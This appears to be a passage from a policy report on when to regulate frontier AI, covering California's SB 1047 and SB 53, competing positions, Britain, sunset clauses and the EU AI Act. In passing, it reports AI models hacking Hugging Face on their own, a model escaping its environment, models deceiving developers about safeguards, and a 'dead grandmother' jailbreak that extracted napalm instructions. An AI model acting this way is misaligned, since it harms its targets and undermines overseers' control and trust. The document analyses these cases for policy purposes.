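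Lofgren overstated one point when she said the bill made companies adhere to federal and industry guidance that did not yet exist. The final text only told them to consider it. But she was right that the tests were immature, and her objection applies strongly to the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Two years later, however, the White House had finished a federal framework for testing AI models but had not published it, so following her advice would have meant waiting until after the Hugging Face hack.

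Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, thought delay was the greater danger. In August 2024, they wrote to the state's leaders with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the "bare minimum" and said some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. They predicted that dropping its basic measures would look even more clearly mistaken within a year, once developers had released more capable systems.

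In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) argued that much more capable models were coming and that governments had to act before their release, because an openly released model cannot be taken back. He pointed to one that people were already using to generate child abuse images on a massive scale. He also wanted legal duties to replace voluntary commitments, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. Wiener similarly said that the bill codified promises the largest companies had already made, which nobody could enforce while they stayed voluntary.

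Anthropic's August letter to Newsom (2024) came closest to stating Collingridge's dilemma. The company wrote that rapid progress made regulation urgent but also meant that safety methods still looked more like research problems than settled practice. It thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, while prescriptive rules might start to make sense in two to three. These periods overlap, so serious misuse might become possible while a state was still waiting for settled practice.

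Anthropic favored "very adaptable" regulation, such as requiring a safety process without dictating its contents. It judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but said it was not certain. It also had less to lose from the bill than a rival without a safety policy, because it already had one. Its forecast held up fairly well. The Hugging Face hack, 23 months after the letter, showed that the models had the kind of hacking ability Anthropic had expected, although they acted without a criminal's help.

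Two of the bill's best-known opponents hardly discussed timing. One of them, OpenAI (2024), wrote that "the AI revolution is only just beginning" and that the bill could slow it, but its main argument was that national security was the federal government's responsibility. In practice, leaving the issue to the federal government would also have meant waiting, because Congress had no law ready.

In a Fortune opinion article, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected to liability for other people's misuse, an arbitrary size threshold, and a "kill switch" that she thought would devastate open-source development. Passing the same bill two years later would not have met those objections. Her fear about the kill switch was largely misplaced, since the Assembly committee had explained in June that the shutdown duty applied only to copies a developer controlled. Her concern about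 liability was stronger, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot supervise what people do with them.

### What the experts reported

Newsom chose Li to lead the expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had opposed the bill and that her AI company had raised $230 million. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, Newsom said the group's work would focus on the trajectory analysis he had found missing.

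In June 2025, the group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report sets out principles for legislation without endorsing any bill, and none of its main chapters is a forecast of where AI is going. The group argued that legislators should not rely only on harms that have already happened. Because the science of testing AI was immature, it also counted historical cases, simulations, modelling and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evidence.

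If history and modelling count as evidence, California already had a good deal of it in 2024, which undercut much of the case for waiting. The group also recommended laws that would produce more evidence, including disclosure duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and it considered outside evaluation a key way to make companies more transparent. On this view, a lack of evidence is one reason to pass a disclosure law.

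Bommasani and colleagues also warned that early choices can shape a technology's path for a long time, and cited the early internet. They advised governments to act during "policy windows", periods when legislation is politically possible. Newsom had treated time mainly as a chance to learn, but his experts added that waiting could also close off choices, which is Collingridge's power problem.

In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener's office quotes a passage describing growing evidence, even since the March 2025 draft, that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concerns about loss of control had also grown. Much of this evidence came from what developers had chosen to report, so the state was relying on the voluntary disclosure that SB 1047 would have made compulsory.

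### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener wrote SB 53 too, and drew on the group's recommendations.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to a new state division | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Duty of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care | Follow the company's own framework |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |
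| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Fines for developers without harm or imminent threat | Yes | Rarely | Yes |

SB 53 also kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. It created no new liability for harm caused by AI, and it dropped the requirement that data centre operators identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model.

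The last row of the table shows that SB 53, the milder law, is stricter on one point. This is less surprising given that its duties are mostly ones that officials can check without deciding whether a model is safe. For example, they can fine a company for failing to publish a framework even if they don't know which tests work. SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for most incidents. The main omission is Anthropic's idea of making companies liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in August 2024 that with transparency alone, developers might publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval.

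### What the year bought and what it cost

The veto delayed developers' publication duties by only a year, from January 2025 to January 2026. It delayed enforcement very little, because SB 1047's main penalties would not have applied until January 2026 anyway. There is no publicly known catastrophe from 2025 that SB 1047 would have prevented. This does not prove Bengio and colleagues wrong, because they had said only that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. They had also expected the case for the bill to look stronger within a year, and the evidence of danger did grow in that time.

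In return, California got a law that officials could realistically enforce and other states were willing to copy. SB 53 also added a new kind of incident report, which a developer must file with the state if it catches a model deceiving it about its safeguards during testing in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Researchers published prominent demonstrations of deceptive behaviour in December 2024, after the veto, so the requirement may be an example of learning by waiting. The gain was probably modest, since SB 1047's broader definition of an incident could have covered some of the same behaviour.

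California learned much less about thresholds. The experts advised legislators to be ready to replace a measure that stopped working, and DeepSeek had already shown how the compute threshold could fail. SB 53 removed SB 1047's minimum training cost but kept its compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

The bigger loss from the veto was the duties that the replacement law left out, and the Hugging Face hack suggests how useful they might have been. SB 1047 would have required a report when a covered model acted on its own without a user's request, or when important controls failed, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The duty would have applied even if nobody was injured and even if the model was not yet on sale. OpenAI could have disputed that hacking one company raised the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the models might have been too small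 or too cheap to count. Even so, the vetoed bill was much more likely to cover the hack than the law that replaced it. The changes OpenAI requested in August 2026, to cover models still in training or evaluation, would restore part of what Newsom had vetoed.

SB 1047 might not have worked as written. Companies could have challenged it in court, auditors might have struggled to apply standards that barely existed, and a stricter California law might have increased support in Congress for the moratorium on state AI laws. These possibilities make it hard to judge how valuable the bill's duties would have been, but they count more against the bill's details than against having a law in 2025.

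### New evidence or politics?

The second law was much weaker than SB 1047, which suggests that growing evidence of danger was not the main reason Newsom changed his mind. It also covered only the largest developers, the same limit that Newsom had said would create a false sense of security. It omitted outside audits, although his own experts had recommended outside evaluation. A shortage of qualified auditors may partly explain that omission, as may the lobbying that weakened other parts of the bill.

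The evidence still had some influence. The experts gave Newsom a reasoned case for disclosure, which carried more weight because a leading critic of SB 1047 had helped lead the work. Their report was also politically useful because Newsom, who had called the first bill unscientific, could now say that the second followed expert advice. Congress's rejection of the moratorium in July 2025 removed another obstacle. It is impossible to tell from a single case exactly how much each of these influences mattered.

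The most likely explanation is that SB 53 required less. Developers had less reason to fight it, and Newsom needed much less evidence to defend it. But he could have defended the same disclosure duties in 2024, when even Anthropic supported a duty to publish in its critical July letter. A separate bill containing only those duties would have let California start collecting evidence a year earlier, while the legislature continued to debate liability, audits and bans on release.

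## Legislate now, wait or prepare: positions since 2023

Beyond the dispute over one bill, SB 1047, several writers since 2023 have set out general positions on when governments should regulate frontier AI. They disagree about how soon a model could do serious damage and which half of the Collingridge dilemma is worse.

### Regulating before release

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, which introduced the term "frontier" AI model. Six months later Anderljung and one of those co-authors, Korinek, restated the case for early law in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), giving three reasons for acting before harm appeared.

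One problem is that models turn out to have abilities nobody expected. Researchers had been using GPT-3 widely for nine months before they discovered that it did better when asked to think step by step. Safeguards also fail. In April 2023, a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Finally, capabilities spread quickly. An open model about as good as GPT-3 appeared roughly two years after it, and researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

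The point about unexpected abilities is a version of the information problem, which people usually treat as a reason to wait. Anderljung and Korinek instead conclude that if nobody can foresee what a model will do, somebody should have to test it before its public release. They fear the power problem more, because a capability that has spread is very hard to take back.

They wanted regulators to set standards, collect information from developers and enforce the rules, possibly by licensing the release of frontier models and perhaps their development too. For the riskiest models, a company would have to present a "safety case", meaning evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and officials would probe it. The company would supply the evidence because companies know far more about their models than regulators do.

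The best objection is that officials would still have to judge that evidence, using tests that may not work. A licence granted on bad evidence could lead people to trust a dangerous model. Anderljung and Korinek reply that the standards should change as knowledge improves. They would relax the rules if AI proved less risky than expected, and pay more attention to how people use AI if small models came to dominate.

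That is a good answer for standards, which an agency can rewrite, but a weaker one for licensing, because a licensing system creates an agency and a set of licensed companies that both have reasons to keep it. The 2023 case was therefore strong for compulsory testing and reporting but much weaker for licences.

### Relying on existing law

Adam Thierer thinks people should be free to develop and use AI unless someone can show that it causes serious harm, a principle he calls "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock describe him as wanting governments to enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards. Thierer worries more about the information problem than the power problem, and also that a bad early law would be hard to remove.

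Existing law can cover cases its drafters did not foresee. In 2024 a political consultant used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Wildeford says federal regulators used a 1991 law on recorded phone calls to fine the consultant $6 million and a phone company $1 million. Delaying a technology can also lead to deaths when it is safer than what it replaces. Wildeford thinks this may already be true of driverless cars, which have to meet much higher standards than human drivers do.

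Existing law mostly responds to harm and seldom requires anyone to look for it in advance. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Anthropic restricted access to it, but a company that released a similar model to everyone without warning would probably not have broken any law.

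Thierer argued in 2023 that a worldwide system for controlling AI would create serious dangers of its own. This is a reasonable reply to people who want a global licensing body, but a weak objection to a duty to test a model and report the results, which requires no such system.

### Private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a way to regulate early without relying on a government agency to write the rules. A government commission would license several private regulators, and each AI developer could join one or stay out. Each regulator would set safety and security standards and audit its members every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) over a customer's misuse of its model. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent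 would lose this protection.

The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. Ball gave the example of a model that escapes from its secure environment and harms other people. Something close to this happened at OpenAI fifteen months later.

Ball worries more about other groups trying to control a central regulator than about AI companies doing so. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lobby a single agency to hold back products that compete with them. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties but still lacks money and uses outdated computer systems.

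He thinks courts are a poor substitute. If someone commits fraud by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology. Making developers pay for everything people do with it would be like charging them for the misuse of intelligence itself. (The comparison is imperfect, since a phone company does not train its phones to answer questions about weapons.)

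Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would strip all its members of protection. Careful companies would then avoid sharing a regulator with careless ones. But if the three largest developers had joined the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, and the commission might well hesitate. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. He also offers a milder version of the plan, in which protection could end above a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

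Winter and Bullock support the basic idea but note that private bodies cannot force anyone to obey. A company that stayed out would still face lawsuits, which gives it some reason to join, though no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. The plan also requires a legislature to grant an immunity early, and an immunity can be hard to narrow later, as Section 230 shows. Ball's version is safer because companies would have to continue to qualify for the immunity.

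### Voluntary practice first

Wildeford would let companies try safety practices before governments make them compulsory. A company writes its own policy, other companies and governments agree on shared commitments, and the practices that work become normal in the industry. If some companies then refuse to follow these practices, or the practices prove too weak, legislators can write them into law and add to them. Wildeford's argument starts from the information problem, and holds that a practice that has worked voluntarily is less likely to backfire when it becomes law.

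Voluntary practice can also have legal force before any statute exists. When someone sues a company for negligence, courts often compare its conduct with that of similar companies. If most frontier developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. Following industry practice is not always a defense, however. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of their competitors did not carry them either.

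Wildeford raises the main objection himself. Aviation had decades to turn custom into regulation, while AI systems often go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task in two or three years. He answers that governments may have to step in earlier than usual and accept some bad trade-offs.

That concession brings Wildeford close to the people who want early law. He, Anderljung and Korinek all want company practice to shape the rules, and all think voluntary practice will not be enough. They differ over how much proof a legislator needs that a practice works, and Wildeford does not say how much would satisfy him.

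### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's essay *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, offers another way to avoid choosing between early and late law. Governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on being able to write good ones later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
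- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

The fourth matters most for timing. Someone who accepts only the first three could still favor waiting for better evidence, if a government could hire experts and set up secure testing in a few months.

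Their first proposal is to collect information in two ways. Companies would publish what they safely can, as California and New York require, and send more sensitive details privately to a federal agency. Auditors would later check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it.

Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risk, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance might not qualify. A Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law. American railway workers already have similar protection.

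They would support testing by giving CAISI a permanent basis in law, more money and a wider role, and by subsidising independent testers. They suggest higher pay and faster hiring for staff, and a "reserve corps" of private experts for the government to call on in emergencies. They also want the government to set security standards to help companies protect their models from theft. They oppose blocking state laws before a federal replacement exists.

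Winter and Bullock's claim that these measures would hinder innovation very little is mostly convincing. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which about five companies would each have had to send the government an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Companies that commented on it asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are a bigger burden and that badly written rules could expose trade secrets.

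Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock say a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition. This argument goes too far, because it would justify almost any spending and so cannot help a government choose between measures. Winter and Bullock would also use political capital almost without limit, but a legislature that spends a year on hiring rules has less time for audits or liability.

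### Could preparation become permanent delay?

A more serious objection is that a government might prepare for so long that strict rules become impossible to pass. Some of the evidence for this comes from Winter and Bullock themselves, who note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 and conclude that a broad ban on state AI laws would probably not lead to federal rules. If Congress is that unreliable, it may also fail to act when officials report that strict rules are needed.

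One possible reply is that agencies with flexible powers would not need a new statute each time. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have such powers, including the power to redefine which models a law covers. But they say the measures they list are not weighty regulatory powers. They left out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them, and they cite the Defense Department's attempts to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. An official who understood that a model was dangerous might therefore have no authority to stop its release.

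They also argue that much stricter proposals, such as a treaty banning frontier development, currently have no realistic chance, so people who want them lose nothing by supporting preparation in the meantime. This argument holds unless a mild law makes a stronger one less likely. California's experience is encouraging, since the state was working on mandatory standards within a year of SB 53 taking effect. The White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 could make stronger laws less likely by giving Congress an excuse to wait.

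The essay gives no test for when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation would not be enough if serious dangers were already appearing. They wrote three months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that incident was serious enough to count. Unless a government decides beforehand what would count, it can treat every new incident as a reason to prepare a little longer.

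### Britain's conditions for legislating

Britain has come closest to trying this approach. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government warned against legislating too early. It asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields, without giving them a new legal duty to do so. That November it set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models.

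The government's response to its consultation, in February 2024, accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once people understood the risks better. It also set conditions for binding rules on the most capable models. Ministers would have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and that they had found targeted measures that would help. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant developers would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and be confident that a law would not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

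Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), ministers reportedly wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the safety institute into an arm's-length public body. The paper advises against rushing, arguing that some of the commitments would be hard to turn into law and that Parliament should leave technical details to expert bodies.

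In 2025 newspapers reported that the government had delayed the bill, first to stay in step with the new Trump administration and then to write a broader one that would also cover copyright. By October 2026 there was still no bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer that copies material without permission may have to pay the owners, but no law forbids it to train a model. A ban on training in Britain would also not affect models that companies train abroad and sell there.

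On 30 November 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He quoted a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the letter.

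Burnham responded by seeking a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

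### Were the conditions met?

By late 2026 most of the 2024 conditions had been met, on a fair reading. The government's own experts doubted that existing safeguards would be enough. Companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, as the poor grades in the Seoul commitments tracker suggest. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

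Existing powers also fell short. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. Burnham acknowledged that the cybersecurity bill before Parliament did not fully deal with AI.

Whether a law meets the condition about innovation depends on what it requires. California's disclosure duties had been in force for eleven months without any obvious slowdown in AI development, so a similar British law would probably have met the condition. There was less reason to be confident that a law giving the power to block models would do so.

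The conditions had little effect because they contained no measurable standard or deadline, and because the ministers who wanted to wait also judged whether they had been met. A change of government then made them irrelevant. Labour had promised to legislate anyway, and later delayed for reasons that were not among the conditions.

People who want a bill also disagree about what should be in it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single regulator and rules for the whole AI supply chain in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Campaigners who signed the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) are mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to redress. A short bill on frontier safety would disappoint many of them, but a broad one would take much longer to write.

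Britain has one good reason for caution that the conditions hardly cover. Most frontier developers are American, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests their models by agreement. The Tony Blair Institute warned that making AISI a regulator would damage the trust this testing depends on. A strict British law might also lead companies to delay or withhold models in Britain. These risks are a strong argument against a British licensing system, but a weak one against requiring companies to give British officials the documents and incident reports they already have to produce for California.

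The new condition, international agreement, may be harder to meet than the old ones. Burnham is aiming for a G20 summit in November 2027, and agreement depends on governments Britain does not control. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, President Trump told a United Nations meeting in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham proposed global principles there. Burnham has accepted that governments may need to introduce some safeguards before the summit.

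Britain's experience partly supports the objection to radical optionality. Britain built what Winter and Bullock call a world-leading institute, with about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and the institute gave the prime minister the kind of warning it was set up to give. But ministers still had no power to act on it. Only days after the warning, it is too early to call the policy a failure, because Parliament may still pass a law, and the institute's knowledge would make that law better. Even so, a government that wants to prepare should create some legal powers while it hires experts.

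### Critics of the framing

Some legal scholars think the question of whether to act early or late leaves out too much. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, calls the usual account incomplete because it treats ignorance as a feature of the technology. Governments also create ignorance. When rival countries restrict trade, investment and data in the name of national security, their regulators learn less from one another. The American directive of June 2026 that barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models is a plausible example, since researchers abroad cannot easily study models they are not allowed to use. Government restrictions are thus an additional cause of Collingridge's information problem, not a replacement for it.

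Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, uses the Collingridge dilemma to think about when to act, but rejects the fatalism that people sometimes draw from it. In his 2025 book on global AI governance, reviewed by Chesterman (2026) in *Architecture Without an Architect*, he argues against assuming that AI's future is either too speculative or too inevitable for anyone to make useful decisions now. He wants institutions that can cope with changes in the technology, law and world politics, and he offers tools for designing them rather than a single plan.

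Chesterman mainly criticizes Maas for repeatedly writing about what "we" should do, when the people with power over AI have different interests. A few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Governments can still control chips and markets, but may have little reason to use that power for a common purpose. The same criticism applies to much of the debate about timing, which tends to assume that governments will act once they know enough. Chesterman also observes that major international institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. He accepts that the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer shows governments can sometimes move quickly, but sees much less agreement about AI.

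## Provisional and staged legislation

A legislature that cannot tell whether a safety measure is ready for law has options between a permanent statute and no statute. It can pass a law that expires on a set date, require officials to review it, phase in its duties, or apply it to a small group first as a trial.

### What each device is for

A statute with a sunset clause expires unless a majority of legislators renews it. This eases the information problem, because a mistaken rule can lapse without the majority vote for repeal that an ordinary statute would require.

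Automatic expiry also bears on the power problem. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years. He thought the power of repeal was no substitute, because factions could take control of a legislature and block repeal. Madison replied that regular expiry would make property less secure and cause violent struggles over renewal.

Under a mandatory review, officials must examine a law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever they find. The review can produce information, but legislators are free to ignore it.

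Phasing in duties by date mainly addresses the power problem. Legislators pass the law while political conditions are favourable, and companies and regulators get time to prepare before the costs begin. The delay can also help with the information problem if somebody uses it to work out the technical details.

Governments can learn from experimental laws and regulatory sandboxes. An experimental law applies to some places or companies for a limited time, so officials can compare them with the rest. In a sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test products under supervision, usually with some rules relaxed.

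### How temporary laws end

The law professor Jacob Gersen made the best-known case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature that passes a temporary law has to decide again when the law expires, and by then it has better evidence. Gersen thought expiry dates were especially useful for laws on newly recognised risks and laws passed in a panic after a disaster. However, legislators have to spend time and political effort on the same subject again.

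Sofia Ranchordás, who compared American, Dutch and German practice in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also wants legislatures to use these devices more, particularly for new technology. But she found that governments often treat the evaluation as an afterthought, which removes much of the reason for having an end date.

No good overall figure exists for how often temporary laws lapse, and the rate depends heavily on the subject. The most evidence comes from American states, most of which passed laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s that scheduled government agencies for abolition. In 1982 Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, looked at about 1,500 reviews. Legislators had abolished nearly a fifth of the agencies, many of them minor, changed almost a third, and kept most of the others much as they were. The reviews took so much work that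 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their schemes by 1990.

Some temporary federal laws have lapsed, and others have become permanent. The 1994 ban on assault weapons lapsed after ten years. Congress extended a tax credit for research, first passed in 1981, more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Many temporary tax laws have expiry dates because these make a measure look cheaper in official budget forecasts, so their renewal is little evidence that Congress learned from how they worked.

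The surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act are a closer parallel, because Congress passed them quickly in 2001 to deal with a danger it did not understand well. It gave 16 provisions an end date of December 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed the other two, and in 2015 it stopped the government from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. It let both provisions lapse in 2020.

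The expiry date gave reformers an opportunity in 2015 because supporters of the powers needed a vote to keep them. But the crucial information had come from Edward Snowden's leak two years earlier. Before then, Congress had renewed the same powers several times without the public knowing how the government was using them. A sunset clause on an AI safety law would have the same weakness if legislators had to rely on what developers chose to tell them.

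Utah included a sunset clause in its 2024 AI law, which requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI. The law was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. They made this correction quickly, but it was probably not very well informed because they had less than a year's experience with the law.

### What reviews and experiments can find out

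A review date does not guarantee a review. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years. It then cut the limit by 90%, after a Missouri group sued over the overdue review and a court set a deadline. The duty to review eventually worked, but only because outsiders could enforce it in court.

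AI safety laws are also hard to review because the worst harms are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year without a law, and the law halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95% without the law and 97.5% with it, so legislators could learn almost nothing from five quiet years about whether the law worked. They would need evidence that accumulates faster, such as near misses, failed safeguards and the results of outside tests, so a temporary law should require companies to report these from the start.

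Experimental laws work best when their effects stay in the area where they apply. The Netherlands, for example, is letting licensed growers supply cannabis shops in ten municipalities, which researchers can compare with municipalities under the old rules. Laws on frontier models can't be tested this way, because people use the same model everywhere. Dividing frontier developers into two groups is also unlikely to give a clear result, because there are too few of them.

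Ranchordás has made a related complaint that many sandboxes have vague aims and no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether their results would hold more widely. One of the better studies, by Cornelli and three other economists, found that financial start-ups in Britain's sandbox raised about 15% more capital after joining, compared with firms that had not joined. This is good evidence that sandboxes help small companies attract investors, but not that they make customers safer or help regulators write better rules.

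The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox. The EU has postponed the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm VdA. These sandboxes may be useful for a hospital supplier that is unsure how the rules apply to its product. They will probably matter much less for frontier developers, which already test their models at length and whose main risks extend far beyond what a supervised trial in one country can cover.

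### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious example of staged AI law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in steps over the next three years. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, changed several of the dates.

| Duties | Original start | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
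| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
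| Standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement did not apply to the duties for frontier models. It mainly affected "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as employment, credit and medical devices. Standalone systems got 16 more months, and those built into products got 12.

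The official explanation is that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than legislators had expected. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish. This is a sensible reason, because a company cannot follow a standard that does not exist. The regulation also says that experience with the early duties can inform the later ones, which is the main argument for staging a law.

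Lobbying played a part too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. The general-purpose duties may have been harder to postpone because they were about to begin and a finished code of practice already explained how to comply with them, while the high-risk duties still lacked standards.

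The delay has a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under the old dates, a hiring tool first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply at once. Now its developer can keep selling it indefinitely without complying, provided the design stays much the same. Each month of delay therefore exempts more products and gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid redesigning.

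The timing also rewarded companies that had not prepared. The EU published the change on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for standalone systems were due to start. Companies that had bet on a postponement saved the money that others had already spent on complying by the original date. More companies may make the same bet before the next deadline.

The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not the 2029 report. The Commission will therefore have 20 months of experience with standalone high-risk systems to draw on, instead of the originally planned three years, and only one year with those built into products.

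Reopening a law can also make it stricter. The legislators who postponed the high-risk duties also added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent, citing the widespread use of such tools since 2024. In the same regulation, they weakened the duty to train staff about AI. Companies previously had to ensure their employees' understanding, but now they must only take measures to support it.

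The Commission's powers to amend parts of the Act, including its thresholds, last for five years. They then renew automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the powers at any time. This gives legislators a regular occasion to take the powers back, without the risk that they lapse through inattention.

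### The federal bills of 2026

American legislators have instead proposed an expiry date for the preemption of state law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made large developers publish safety frameworks, follow them, and pay licensed outside bodies to check them. It would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, that preemption would have ended after three years, but the summary gives no end date for the safety duties.

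Roll Call reported that the draft would have preempted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already begun an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's state. Carson said the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling.

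In July, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It narrowed the preemption to three subjects (disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting) but removed the expiry date.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating AI model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |
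| End of preemption | After three years | None |
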